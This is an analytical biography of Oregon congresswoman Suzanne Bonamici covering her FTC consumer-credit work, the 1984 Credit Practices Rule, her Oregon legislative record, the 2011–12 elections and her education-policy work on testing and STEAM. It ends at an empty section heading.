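# Suzanne Bonamici: from consumer-protection lawyer to member of Congress

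## Education and work as a consumer lawyer, to 2006

Suzanne Bonamici (born 1954) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who represents Oregon's 1st Congressional District in the US House of Representatives. She served in the Oregon House from 2007 to 2008 and in the Oregon Senate from 2008 to 2011. She won her seat in Congress on January 31, 2012, in a special election to fill a vacancy, and KBND's *Oregon's Congressional Delegation Holds Seats* reported her latest re-election in November 2026. She serves on the House education and science committees. Each committee and subcommittee has a chair from the majority party, who calls the hearings and largely decides which bills the members take up, and a ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, who leads that party's work. The parties swap these posts when control of the House changes, as it will in January 2027 after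 the Democratic win described in OPB's *‘The formula that she has is working’* (2026).

### Legal Aid and law school

Bonamici grew up in Michigan, where her father worked at a local bank and handled loans to car dealers and car buyers. She moved to Oregon with friends in the 1970s and enrolled in a two-year program for legal assistants at Lane Community College in Eugene. She also began volunteering at Lane County Legal Aid, which helps people who cannot afford a lawyer.

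The fullest account of that work is *OR-1*, an interview by Carla Axtman that the political blog BlueOregon ran in 2011, during Bonamici's first run for Congress. Bonamici started with intake interviews, finding out who qualified for help and referring people to someone who could give it. She then counseled people about money, mostly people with unpaid bills and some who faced bankruptcy. She told Axtman that many of them had lost a job or a spouse, or had medical bills and too little insurance, and were struggling "because of something that happened to them." She said this shaped her choice of career.

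Accounts differ on when Bonamici worked at Legal Aid. *About Suzanne*, the Bonamici for Congress campaign biography, says she worked there "during college", but a shorter summary on the same page mentions law school first and then says she started her career at Legal Aid. The Catt Center at Iowa State University says she worked there during both college and law school. Her own 2011 account, the better source, says she started while at community college. The order matters because she says working under Legal Aid's attorneys made her want to become a lawyer.

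Bonamici earned an associate degree in 1978 and then went to the University of Oregon, where she received a bachelor's degree in 1980 and a law degree in 1983, according to the congressional biography in Voteview's *BONAMICI, Suzanne (1954-)*. As an undergraduate she studied journalism, concentrating on advertising and public relations, and liked writing copy.

### At the Federal Trade Commission

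Bonamici spent the summer before her last year of law school in Washington as an intern at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. She enjoyed working in its advertising practices division and applied for a permanent job, hoping for the Seattle office, with San Francisco as her second choice. As she remembered it, the Reagan administration was not hiring in the regional offices, so she drove across the country to become a staff attorney at headquarters.

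There she joined the Credit Practices Division, which dealt with lending to individuals. Her work centered on three federal statutes.

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 makes lenders state the cost of a loan in a standard form before the borrower signs. The two key figures are the finance charge in dollars and the annual percentage rate. Suppose a lender offers $1,000 at "6 percent", adds $60 in interest at the start and collects the $1,060 in twelve equal monthly payments. Because the borrower repays part of the $1,000 each month, the true annual rate is nearly 11 percent. The Act requires the lender to disclose that higher rate, which the borrower can compare with other offers.

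The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later, Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. A lender that turns someone down must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the companies that keep files on how people pay their debts. It limits who may see a file, requires reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and lets people find out what is in it and dispute mistakes. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must tell the applicant which company supplied it.

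In *Newest freshman Bonamici brings focus on protecting consumers to Hill*, a profile in The Hill from her first weeks in Congress, Bonamici said she had also worked on mortgage fraud. She met her husband, Michael Simon, in Washington, and in 1986 they moved to Oregon to raise a family.

### The Credit Practices Rule

None of those three statutes caps interest, and they mostly leave the harsher terms of a loan contract alone. The FTC could go further, because the FTC Act lets it write rules against unfair practices across an industry. In March 1984, soon after Bonamici finished law school, it published such a rule for consumer credit. Most of the work had been done years earlier. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule; Credit Practices* (1984) describes an investigation that began in 1972 and ten weeks of hearings, with 319 witnesses, that ended in January 1978. The contact for the rule was in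 the Division of Credit Practices, but Bonamici did not mention the rule in the 2011 interview. It is still a good example of how this kind of regulation changed an ordinary loan.

From March 1, 1985, the rule barred finance companies, retailers and other lenders under the FTC's authority from using four kinds of contract term:

- confessions of judgment, in which the borrower agreed in advance that the lender could get a court judgment without notice or a hearing;
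- waivers of exemption, in which the borrower gave up the state laws that protect basic possessions from seizure;
- wage assignments that the borrower could not revoke, which let the lender collect part of the borrower's pay directly from an employer without suing;
- security interests in household goods that the loan had not paid for, which let the lender take furniture, clothing or appliances already in the home.

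Lenders also had to give cosigners a separate notice warning that they might have to repay the whole debt. The wording of the sample clauses reprinted in the FTC's guide for businesses helps explain why borrowers missed them. One authorizes "any attorney of any court of record" to appear for the borrower and confess judgment. The sociologist David Caplovitz studied 245 Philadelphia debtors whose lenders had used such a clause, and only 14 percent had known it was in the contract.

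The last part of the rule dealt with "pyramided" late fees. Suppose a loan has twelve monthly payments of $100 and a late fee of $5. The borrower pays the January installment on January 20 instead of January 1, and owes one fee. On February 1 the borrower sends $100, on time. The lender puts $5 of it toward the January fee, counts the remaining $95 as an incomplete February payment, and charges another $5. The same thing happens every month after that. By December the borrower has paid all twelve installments, eleven of them on time, and still owes $60 in fees, instead of the $5 owed under the rule.

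General Motors' finance company was the only participant in the proceeding to defend this practice. It argued that a lender has collection costs as long as any amount remains unpaid. The FTC answered that lenders did not try to collect from customers who owed only an old late fee. It still let lenders charge a fee for each period in which an actual installment stayed unpaid.

To call a practice unfair, the FTC had to find that it caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. The second test was the difficult one, since nobody had forced these borrowers to sign or to fall behind. To explain why borrowers fell behind, the FTC relied partly on another Caplovitz study, of debtors in default. Loss of income was a reason for 48 percent of them, a quarter said they had knowingly taken on too much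 debt, and 5 percent admitted to irresponsibility. The FTC acknowledged that people may go easy on themselves in such a survey. But lenders, who had no reason to flatter their debtors, also ranked unemployment first when a national commission surveyed them, with too much debt second or third. Bonamici said she had learned much the same thing at Legal Aid.

The FTC argued that shopping around before signing was close to useless. If 80 percent of lenders use a clause, the chance that three picked at random all use it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. So a borrower who reads three contracts full of legal jargon is slightly more likely than not to find no alternative. The witnesses the FTC cited on how similar local contracts were included one from Lane County Legal Aid.

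### Fair competition and the price of credit

Bonamici has defended consumer protection law partly on the grounds that it helps honest businesses. Some people call it anti-business, she told The Hill in 2012, but "consumer protection levels the playing field." Without enforcement, a company that cheats gains an advantage over competitors that follow the rules.

That works well for fraud, but it needs some adjusting for loan terms that were legal in many states until the FTC banned them. The reasoning behind the 1984 rule fits those terms. A lender that dropped the harsh clauses would have to explain to customers what a waiver of exemption was and why it mattered, and its competitors could then copy the contract without paying to educate customers. The gentler contract would also appeal most to people who expected to have trouble paying, so the lender would end up with more defaults than its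 rivals. A rule that binds all lenders removes that disadvantage.

Lenders had a serious reply, which was that collection remedies are part of what makes a loan worth offering. Without them, a lender spends more on screening and collection and loses more to bad debts, then recovers the money by charging higher interest or turning people down. Those turned down will be the riskiest applicants, who are often the poorest and whom the rule is supposed to help. Robert Shay, a Columbia University business professor who testified for the finance companies' trade association, made this point about waivers of exemption, which he said allowed lenders to accept people "of marginal creditworthiness who might otherwise have to be denied credit."

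The FTC conceded much of this. It accepted that borrowers as a group gain something when lenders' costs fall. It also compared the rule to insurance against the worst consequences of default, and admitted that some consumers might prefer not to buy the insurance. The dispute was therefore about how large the costs were.

The best estimate came from James Barth and Anthony Yezer, economists at George Washington University. Using the trade association's data on thousands of loans, they compared a hypothetical state with no limits on remedies to the same state with nearly all the limits first proposed. They estimated that the limits would raise interest rates by 0.192 of a percentage point, or about $1.92 a year on a steady debt of $1,000. The final rule was milder than the one they modeled, so the real effect may have been smaller. An earlier study by Barth, Yezer and others found no significant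 link between bans on remedies and the share of applicants whom finance companies rejected.

These numbers are uncertain. Errors in a table of state laws had invalidated the first round of Barth and Yezer's results. The FTC said the statistical work could not determine whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs, and concluded from it only that the effect was unlikely to be large in either direction.

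It then looked at Wisconsin, Iowa and Connecticut, which already had laws at least as strict as the original proposal. Lenders there testified that they still served the same kinds of customers by the same standards. Interest rates in these states tended to be lower than in states without such limits. The rate comparison proves little because the states differed in other ways, but the lenders' testimony is harder to dismiss because they had every reason to report any damage they saw. Iowa's banking superintendent reported a small rise in collection costs, which he or she traced mainly to a provision that the federal rule lacked.

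Part of the explanation is that the FTC had left lenders their most valuable remedies. They could still sue, repossess a car or, after winning in court, take money from wages. The property they could no longer take was worth much less to them than to the borrower. Used furniture sells for very little, and lenders mostly used it as a threat. This is probably the best answer to Shay, though it would not justify banning the stronger remedies. The FTC also dropped several of its original proposals for lack of evidence.

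The finance companies' association and South Carolina's consumer affairs department challenged the rule in court. By law, judges had to set aside a rule that lacked substantial evidence in the record. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *American Financial Services Ass'n v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), with Judge Wald writing the opinion and Judge Tamm dissenting. The FTC reviewed the rule some years later and kept it unchanged. Some consumer advocates came to think it had achieved too little. As the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau prepared to open, the National Consumer Law Center complained that lenders had replaced the banned practices with new ones that were just as harmful.

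### Franchises, schools and Salem

Back in Oregon, Bonamici joined a law firm and practiced franchise law. In a franchise, a small owner pays to run a business under a larger company's name and system. Several of her clients had spent their life savings on one, she told Axtman, and then did not get the income they had been led to expect. The case she remembered best involved a man who had moved from another state and put his savings into a business tied to an oil company. The company then bought the competing business down the street and, by her account, failed to support him. The dispute went to litigation and was settled, and only her side of it is available. Clients like these help explain why she does not see consumer protection and business as opponents. They were business owners who complained, much as a borrower might, that the other side had known more about the deal than they did.

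After her second child was born, Bonamici stopped practicing law to stay at home. She volunteered in her children's schools and with the Beaverton School District, and her campaign biography also lists the Classroom Law Project, the Beaverton Education Foundation and several theaters. She first went to the state Capitol in Salem for rallies in support of education.

She also began volunteering in political campaigns, starting with that of Elizabeth Furse, a Democrat who in the 1990s held the congressional seat Bonamici later won. In 2001 she took a part-time job as a legislative assistant to Diane Rosenbaum, then a member of the Oregon House. "I got to learn how the legislative process and the building worked," she said. She stayed on the House staff until 2006, when she ran for a House seat herself.

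## Oregon legislature and the 2012 special election

Bonamici succeeded Brad Avakian, a civil rights lawyer who later became her main Democratic rival for Congress, in both of her seats in the Oregon legislature. In 2006 Avakian gave up his seat in House District 34 to run for the state Senate, and he was among those who called to urge her to run for it. She won with 61.5 percent of the vote, against 36 percent for the Republican, Joan Draper. In 2008 Avakian left the Senate to become state labor commissioner, and commissioners from Washington and Multnomah counties appointed Bonamici to his seat in Senate District 17, which she held from that May. She ran unopposed in November 2008 for the rest of the term and won re-election in 2010 with 64 percent. She resigned on November 21, 2011, two weeks after winning the Democratic nomination for Congress.

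### Payday loans

A payday loan is a small loan at a very high annual rate, usually due on the borrower's next payday. A lender that charges $20 to lend $100 for two weeks is charging about 520 percent a year.

Oregon restricted payday loans before Bonamici took office. In a special session in April 2006, the legislature capped interest at 36 percent a year, allowed a one-time fee of up to $10 per $100 borrowed, and set a minimum term of 31 days. Lenders had until July 2007 to comply. On a $100 loan for 31 days, a borrower would pay about $3 in interest and $10 in fees, which is still an annual rate of about 154 percent.

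In 2007, Bonamici's first session, the legislature extended rate limits to car-title and other consumer loans so that payday lenders could not switch to a similar product. She was then vice-chair of the House consumer protection committee. She told Axtman that she had spent a lot of time on payday lending with Representative Paul Holvey and the new House speaker, Jeff Merkley. Merkley, by then a US senator, called her "an integral part of our team" in The Hill, though he was talking about her work in general.

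Her campaign later went further, saying in her statement in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2012) that she "stopped predatory payday lenders." That gives her too much credit, because she entered the legislature after the main cap had passed. Avakian, who was in the House in 2006, told Axtman that he and Merkley had written a bill that "pushed [payday lenders] out of the State of Oregon."

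Avakian meant that as a boast, but it is also the best argument against the law. If lenders leave, their customers lose a loan that some may have preferred to a bounced check or an unpaid bill. Robert Shay had made a similar objection to the FTC's credit rule, but it is stronger here because Oregon cut the price of these loans by well over half, while the FTC had left interest rates alone.

In Congress, Bonamici introduced the House version of Merkley's Stop Abuse and Fraud in Electronic (SAFE) Lending Act. The bill targeted online payday lenders, which can reach Oregon borrowers from places where state regulators have little power. It would have required these lenders to follow the law of the borrower's home state and given borrowers more control over withdrawals from their bank accounts. Congress did not pass it.

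### Schools and business

In the 2011 session Bonamici sponsored a repeal of state education mandates that she thought were unnecessary or duplicated other laws. One example she gave was a statute requiring schools to teach the Irish potato famine. She told Axtman that teachers would cover the famine anyway, but that the law also made schools show they were complying. She wanted teachers to "spend more time teaching and less time filling out paperwork." She said someone from the newspaper Education Week called her in surprise, because other states were adding mandates. Supporters of mandates usually argue that some schools will drop a subject if they aren't required to teach it, which is a reasonable concern about the famine but much less so about laws that duplicate each other.

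The school pesticide law, SB 637, began as a bill to ban all spraying on school grounds and on routes to schools, which turned out to include almost every road nearby. Bonamici chaired a work group of environmentalists, school employees, scientists and the pesticide industry, whose work led to a law on integrated pest management, which relies first on prevention and uses chemicals only where needed. Her Access to Business Capital Act simplified loan applications for small businesses and put new money into state loan funds. She told The Hill that the act had made a real difference, especially in rural areas, but gave no figures.

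She also worked on a bill to let Oregon join other states in a compact for approving new insurance products. Chip Shields, the Democrat who chaired the Senate consumer protection committee in 2011, feared it would weaken local oversight and did not want to give it a hearing. Bonamici talked him into allowing a vote, and the Senate passed it 28–2.

When she cited this episode as proof of her independence, the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false in *Suzanne Bonamici says she's different from other Democrats* (Har, 2011), since most Senate Democrats had voted for the bill. But Angela Martin, director of the advocacy group Economic Fairness Oregon, told Har that many Democrats would have settled for weaker consumer laws if Bonamici had not pushed them. This evidence suggests that she was good at persuading her own party and seldom disagreed with it.

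### Drawing the congressional map

Oregon's legislature redraws the state's political districts after each census, and Bonamici led the Senate's work on this in 2011. Minutes from May 24, in the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Committee on Redistricting* (2011), list her as chair and Chris Telfer, a Republican, as vice-chair. In the House, where the parties were tied, Democrat Chris Garrett and Republican Shawn Lindsay were co-chairs.

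BlueOregon's *Bonamici ups her public profile on possible race against David Wu* (April 26, 2011) quoted her as "seriously considering" a run in the 1st District. So for about two months she chaired a committee that was redrawing a district she might want to represent. State law, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in Oregon after the 2010 census*, forbids drawing a district to favor a party, an incumbent legislator "or other person."

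Nobody seems to have objected publicly to her double role. David Wu, the Democrat who then held the seat, complained that a map his own party proposed in May would take away about 36,000 of his 87,000 constituents in heavily Democratic Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland. It would also nearly move his house out of the district, he said. House Republicans objected to the whole system and wanted an independent commission to draw future maps. City Club of Portland's *Lines That Don't Divide*, the result of a year-long study that began in February 2011, praised the parties' cooperation that year but warned that legislators who draw the lines are open to conflict-of-interest charges.

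Bonamici's share of the work on the congressional map is unclear. In June she told Stimson (2011), a reporter for The Skanner News, that Garrett had taken the lead. The parties reached a deal about a week later, and the governor signed it on June 30. According to *Redistricting* (Chisholm, 2011), the 1st District lost downtown Portland and several southwest Portland neighborhoods, and gained an industrial area, the Skyline district and Sauvie Island. Republicans had wanted fewer Multnomah County voters in the district, and Chisholm, a Democratic consultant, thought the change probably helped them slightly.

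Reducing the number of Portland voters in the district would be an odd way for a Democrat to favor herself, unless Bonamici wanted fewer of them in a primary. But Portland turned out to be where she had the most support. Bruce Starr, a Republican on her committee, had also considered running for the seat but had ruled it out by April.

The new map could not have helped her win the special election. Multnomah County's *Election Results and Turnout* (2012) confirms that both rounds used the 2001 lines and that the new ones first applied in May 2012. The conflict of interest was nonetheless real in the spring of 2011, when everyone expected the next race for the seat to use the new map.

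### The Democratic primary

Wu's position had been weak for months. After his re-election in 2010, newspapers reported on his odd behavior and published photographs of him in a tiger costume. On July 22, 2011, The Oregonian reported that a young woman had accused him of an unwanted sexual encounter. Within days he announced that he would resign, and he left office on August 3.

Avakian and Brad Witt, a state representative, had entered the race before Wu said he would resign. Bonamici joined them on August 4. Roll Call's *Bonamici Joins Oregon Special Seeking Frontrunner Status* (2011) listed her endorsers, including former governor Barbara Roberts, Attorney General John Kroger and Elizabeth Furse, the former congresswoman she had once volunteered for.

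The three candidates agreed on many issues. At a debate organized by the Oregon AFL-CIO, the state labor federation, they all supported removing the cap on the Social Security payroll tax, which then applied only to the first $106,800 of a person's annual pay. They also supported creating a federal bank to finance infrastructure.

Avakian argued that the other proposals were far too small for the crisis. He wanted a modern version of the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that put millions of unemployed people to work on public projects. President Obama had just proposed $50 billion for infrastructure, which by Avakian's figures would create 5,500 jobs in Oregon, where 190,000 people were out of work. Avakian would have paid for his program by repealing the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, closing corporate loopholes and bringing the troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan. The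 Portland Mercury, a weekly newspaper, endorsed him largely for this plan.

He could also point to a longer record than Bonamici's. He told Axtman that he had written Oregon's renewable energy law, which set a target of 25 percent renewable electricity by 2025, and the first expansion of the state's bottle-deposit law in four decades. He said he could build a consensus, but also knew when to "throw the knock out punch and just win." But Republicans controlled the US House, so a new Democratic member would have had little chance of building a consensus or winning outright on a program that size.

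Witt was a former sawmill worker and union official who represented mostly rural Columbia County. He called himself a "pro-growth Democrat" and told Axtman that unemployment in his legislative district had been around 20 percent and could reach 25 percent in winter. He argued that nearby federal forests were badly overcrowded, and that thinning them would provide timber jobs and reduce pests and severe fires. His was the most specific jobs plan of the three for the rural end of the congressional district, but it offered less to the suburbs, where most of the voters lived.

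At a forum covered in The Independent's *Candidates for Congressional District 1 answer forum questions* (2011), Bonamici supported infrastructure spending to create jobs but pointed out that not everyone does that kind of work. She also wanted help for small businesses, repairs to school buildings, and work sharing, in which an employer cuts hours instead of laying people off. She later favored ending the Bush tax cuts for millionaires, while Avakian and Witt talked of ending them altogether.

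On health care, all three wanted to go beyond the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Witt wanted "something like Medicare for everyone," and Avakian wanted a government-run insurance option first, then a debate about a single public insurer. Bonamici asked for a federal prescription plan and more doctors in rural areas.

The candidates disagreed most clearly over trade. Congress was about to vote on agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama. Avakian and Witt opposed all three, and Witt also wanted to renegotiate existing agreements as far back as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Bonamici said only that she would judge each agreement by its effect on jobs. In December, after the primary and after Congress had approved the agreements, she said she would have voted for the Korean one and against the other two.

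Her rivals could reasonably call this a dodge, since the question was whether she would support three specific agreements whose terms were already settled. In her defense, opposing all three would have been the easy answer in front of a union audience, and Har accepted that Bonamici had been under pressure to do so. Oregon's Democrats in Congress were divided over the agreements.

The state teachers' union, the Oregon Education Association, endorsed Avakian, even though Bonamici had made education central to her campaign. Most other big unions stayed neutral. Willamette Week, a Portland newspaper, reported in September that creditors had sued Avakian four times and that the Internal Revenue Service had filed a $13,120 lien against him in 2005.

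Bonamici won the primary on November 8 with 66 percent of the votes for named candidates, or 65 percent with write-ins included. The Oregon Secretary of State's *November 8, 2011, Special Primary Election Abstracts of Votes* (2011) lists 49,721 votes for her, 16,963 for Avakian and 6,003 for Witt. She won a majority in every county, though only 53 percent in Columbia County, where Witt took 29 percent.

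Bonamici won more votes than all her rivals combined, so a split vote does not explain her win. The count offers little other evidence of why she won. She had better-known endorsers and Avakian had bad press, and she already led 52 percent to 14 in a mid-October SurveyUSA poll. That poll came a month after the first reports about his debts, so it cannot show whether she led before them. The result is also weak evidence of voters' views on trade or public works, since the candidates agreed on so much else.

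### The race against Rob Cornilles

The Republican nominee, Rob Cornilles, owned a sports marketing business and had lost to Wu in 2010. His best argument was his business experience. He had met payroll for 195 consecutive months, employed 60 people over the years and, by his count, helped 500 job seekers find work. In the Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2011), he wrote that "electing another lawyer to Congress won't solve the problems we face." He presented himself as a consensus builder and listed 20 mayors among his supporters.

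Cornilles wanted to close corporate loopholes and lower tax rates for everyone, which he said would produce jobs and revenue. He also wanted to cut regulation and opposed more borrowing to stimulate the economy. Bonamici proposed to reduce the debt by ending the Bush tax cuts for millionaires and tax breaks for big oil companies. Cornilles did not explain in the pamphlet which loopholes would pay for lower rates, and Bonamici did not say how much of the debt her tax increases would cover.

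Bonamici promised to "protect, don't privatize" Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Cornilles did not mention either program, or trade, in his pamphlet statements. Soon after the election, Bonamici told The Hill that she had concerns about a plan from a fellow Democrat, Oregon senator Ron Wyden, and the Republican Paul Ryan, which would let older people take a voucher in place of traditional Medicare. She did not think it would contain costs.

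The Independent Party of Oregon also nominated Bonamici, after a primary with only 87 voters, so the ballot listed her under both parties. House Majority PAC, a Democratic-allied group, spent about $300,000 against Cornilles, mostly on television advertising, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 1st Congressional District special election, 2012*.

On January 31, 2012, Bonamici won by 53.8 percent to 39.6. The final count was 113,404 votes to 83,396, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *January 31, 2012, Special Election Abstracts of Votes* (2012). Most of the remaining votes went to Progressive and Libertarian candidates. Early reports gave slightly different figures because counting was not finished. The percentages below include write-ins.

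| County | Bonamici, primary | Bonamici, special election | Cornilles, special election | Bonamici's lead over Cornilles, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clatsop | 60.3% | 53.9% | 38.5% | 1,750 |
| Columbia | 52.6% | 49.3% | 41.4% | 1,115 |
| Multnomah (part) | 71.0% | 75.2% | 19.9% | 15,244 |
| Washington | 64.8% | 52.0% | 41.6% | 13,753 |
| Yamhill | 68.8% | 42.3% | 49.7% | −1,854 |
| Whole district | 65.2% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 30,008 |

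About half of Bonamici's lead came from the Portland part of the district, which cast only 13 percent of the votes. Without those votes, she would still have won by more than 14,000.

The simplest explanation for Bonamici's victory is that the district was Democratic, though she credited her priorities. Roll Call noted that the party had held the seat for nearly 40 years. In 2010, Wu, the Democrat, won 54.8 percent of the vote and Cornilles, the Republican, won 42.0, according to Ballot Access News' *Oregon Special U.S. House Results* (2012). Bonamici's share was a point lower than Wu's against the same opponent. Cornilles's share also fell, by more than two points, and the smaller parties gained.

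Comparing Bonamici's vote share with Wu's is useful but rough. Wu was an incumbent in a good year for Republicans, and the worst of his troubles were not yet public. Bonamici was a newcomer in a winter election that followed a scandal in her own party. Their similar vote shares don't show whether she was a stronger candidate than Wu or whether voters simply followed their usual party.

It is unclear how much the Democratic advertising affected the result. It may well have added to Bonamici's lead, but it would have changed the winner only if it had switched about 15,000 voters from Cornilles to her.

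## The Education Committee and the STEAM Caucus

Bonamici had made education central to her campaign, but her first committee assignments in 2012 did not include the House Education Committee, which covers schools, colleges, job training and labor law. Democrats call it Education and Labor when they hold the majority, and Republicans call it Education and the Workforce. Her first major bill, in June 2012, was already in the committee's subject area. The bill, the WISE Investment Act, aimed to identify the skills that local employers could not find. She announced her appointment to the committee that December and started in January 2013.

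### Committee posts

| From | Post |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Member of the subcommittees on Higher Education and Workforce Training and on Workforce Protections |
| November 2013 | Left Workforce Protections for Health, Employment, Labor and Pensions |
| January 2015 | Member of Early Childhood, Elementary and Secondary Education and of Health, Employment, Labor and Pensions |
| January 2017 | Vice ranking member of the full committee, with the same two subcommittees |
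| January 2019 | Chair of Civil Rights and Human Services; member of Higher Education and Workforce Investment |
| February 2021 | Chair of Civil Rights and Human Services, second term |
| January 2023 | Ranking member of Early Childhood, Elementary and Secondary Education; member of Higher Education and Workforce Development |
| January 2025 | Ranking member of Early Childhood, Elementary and Secondary Education, second term |

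Bonamici's Democratic colleagues elected her to her first leadership post, vice ranking member, according to Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats' *Scott Announces Democratic Members, Committee Leadership for 115th Congress* (2017). Two years later, when Democrats had the majority, the new committee chair, Bobby Scott of Virginia, set up a subcommittee for civil rights, equal employment, nutrition programs and services for older people. The committee unanimously chose Bonamici to lead it. In *Bonamici Elected Chair of Education and Labor Subcommittee* (Congresswoman Suzanne Bonamici, 2019), she accused the Trump administration of undermining the civil rights of students and workers, and promised oversight of the education and labor departments. Republicans dropped the subcommittee when they took the majority in 2023, and Bonamici then became the senior Democrat on the subcommittee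 that deals with schools.

### Test scores

Bonamici had objected to testing since her years in the Oregon legislature. Congresswoman Suzanne Bonamici's *Full Biography*, as posted on her official site in early 2017, credits her with state legislation to reduce it. Her 2011 repeal of state school mandates had a similar aim, to give teachers more time to teach. In Congress, she criticized the No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush had signed in 2002.

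That law made states test students in reading and math every year from third through eighth grade, and once in high school. Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" toward proficiency for every student. The targets also applied separately to each large enough group of students, including low-income students, students with disabilities and those still learning English. A school could miss its target because one group fell short in math, even if every other group did well. Schools that kept missing their targets faced a set series of penalties.

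Bonamici argued that rating schools on reading and math scores gives them good reason to move time and money into those subjects. In *Conference Report on S. 1177, Student Success Act* (2015), her House speech on the replacement law, she said schools had taken resources from arts, music, history and foreign languages, and that high-stakes testing had taken "much of the joy out of teaching and learning." She based this on visits to schools in her district and gave no figures for how much time the other subjects had lost, but her explanation is plausible.

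The case for annual testing starts from a different problem. A school's average can hide a group of students who are doing badly. Suppose a school has 100 students, 20 of them from low-income families. If 72 of the other 80 pass the state test and only 6 of the 20 do, the school reports a pass rate of 78 percent, which looks respectable even though 70 percent of its low-income students failed. Reporting results separately for each group reveals the gap.

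The Education Trust (2014), an advocacy group, argued that annual statewide tests let parents see how their children compare with others, teachers measure growth from year to year, and policymakers compare schools. A test given every few years would not measure yearly growth, and results would not be comparable if each district chose its own test. Barone, policy director of Democrats for Education Reform, added that annual statewide results help direct scarce money to the students who most need it.

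Bonamici accepted much of this. In the same speech she called No Child Left Behind "well-intentioned but flawed" and said it had helped draw attention to persistent gaps. Her own testing bill, the Support Making Assessments Reliable and Timely (SMART) Act, left the annual state tests in place. It gave states and school districts money to review all their tests and drop the redundant ones, many of which federal law had never required, so The Education Trust and Barone, both firm supporters of annual testing, welcomed it.

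She introduced the bill in December 2014 with Jim Gerlach, a Pennsylvania Republican, and again in January 2015. It went to committee both times. In February 2015 she and another Pennsylvania Republican, Ryan Costello, got a version of it into the House Republicans' bill to replace No Child Left Behind. She still thought the Republican bill had "serious flaws" (Bonamici for Congress, 2015). One was a plan to make money "portable" under Title I, the main federal program for schools with many poor students. A fixed amount would follow each poor child to whatever public school they attended, which Bonamici said would take money from poor communities and send it to affluent districts.

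The Senate passed a different bill, and Bonamici lobbied for a seat on the conference committee of House and Senate members who had to reconcile the two bills. The committee approved a compromise without portability by 39 votes to 1, and President Obama signed it as the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) in December 2015.

Congresswoman Suzanne Bonamici's *Bonamici Provisions Included in Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Public Education* (2015) attributes two of the bill's provisions to her. One came from the SMART Act and supports test reviews, faster results and more time for teachers to plan lessons around them. The other, which she added in the last week of negotiations, supports programs that bring arts and music into science and math courses. She also worked to protect a provision that lets schools spend grants on teaching about safe relationships, but did not claim to have written it.

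She told the House that the new law "reduces testing", which is true only in a limited sense. The required tests she described in *Testimony of U. S. Rep. Suzanne Bonamici* (2016), written for an Oregon House committee, add up to 17: 12 in reading and math across six grades, one of each in high school, and three in science between third and twelfth grade. Congressional Research Service's *Educational Assessment and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2017) confirms that states still had to give 17 tests a year, as before. The reductions had to come from other state and local tests. Even there, the law only allowed the education secretary to set aside money for reviews and states to limit testing time, so how much testing fell depended on what officials chose to do.

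ESSA made a larger change to how states use test results. States now design their own systems for rating schools, which must include a measure other than test scores, such as access to advanced courses. States must still identify the lowest-performing 5 percent of schools, high schools that graduate less than 67 percent of their students, and schools where particular groups of students lag behind. But states and districts decide how to improve those schools.

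They also decide what to do when too few students take the test. ESSA kept the federal rule that at least 95 percent must take part, and a child whose parents opt out counts as missing. Without such a rule, absences could hide a gap. In the example above, if the 14 low-income students who failed had stayed home, the school would have reported a pass rate of 91 percent, but it would have missed the participation target because only 86 percent of students took the test. If a state does nothing about a missed target, schools have little reason to meet it.

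Supporters of the old law could fairly object that exposing a gap is of little use if nobody has to close it. Bonamici shared some of that worry, saying ESSA "could have done more" to ensure timely improvement for groups that lag behind, though she also thought local educators knew best how to improve their schools. Her case against the old penalties, which were the same for very different schools, is stronger than the case that states will act without them.

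### Adding art to science

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and STEAM adds art and design. Bonamici was already promoting STEAM when she joined the Education Committee in January 2013. The next month she and Aaron Schock, an Illinois Republican, started the Congressional STEAM Caucus to encourage schools to teach these subjects together. She was still a co-chair in 2025.

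A caucus of this kind is a voluntary group of members who share an interest. It can hold briefings and find co-sponsors for a bill, but it cannot amend a bill or send one to the House floor. The STEAM provision in ESSA became law because Bonamici had a seat on the conference committee, though the caucus may have helped her find support for it.

Her case for STEAM rested mostly on what employers told her. She said companies across Oregon wanted people who could propose new ideas as well as people with technical skills, and that she never heard one ask for "a good test taker." In *Bonamici Appointed to Workforce Protection & Higher Education and Workforce Training Subcommittees* (2013), her office called a STEAM curriculum essential to creative thinking and problem solving. She has also said that it educates both halves of the brain, but this is a weak argument because people use both halves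 for art and for science.

The employers' evidence is better, but it suggests only that creative workers are valuable. It doesn't show that art in a science class makes students more creative. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to teach the same science to similar classes with and without art, then test both what the students remembered and how well they solved new problems.

Critics usually object that STEAM dilutes STEM by taking class time from science. Students might, for example, spend one of their five weekly science hours decorating a poster about volcanoes. A school could also relabel an ordinary craft project as STEAM and count it toward its science program. Some arts teachers worry instead that art will survive only as a way to make science more appealing.

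Art dilutes the science more in some lessons than in others. Drawing a leaf accurately makes a student look closely at its structure, and designing a bridge is part of engineering, so these activities take little or nothing from the science. The poster does take away from it, and a law that merely encourages "integration" gives teachers no way to distinguish between the two kinds of activity.

ESSA is also too permissive to have changed science teaching much by itself. Under a grant program it created, a district that receives at least $30,000 must spend 20 percent on a "well-rounded education". The district could spend that share on foreign languages, history, civics, computer science or several other subjects without ever combining art with science. Bonamici evidently saw some of this problem. In August 2016 she asked the Education Department to clarify the place of arts education in state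 plans, according to her *Bonamici Makes Recommendations on Implementation of New Education Law* (2016).

### The impeachment of Linda McMahon

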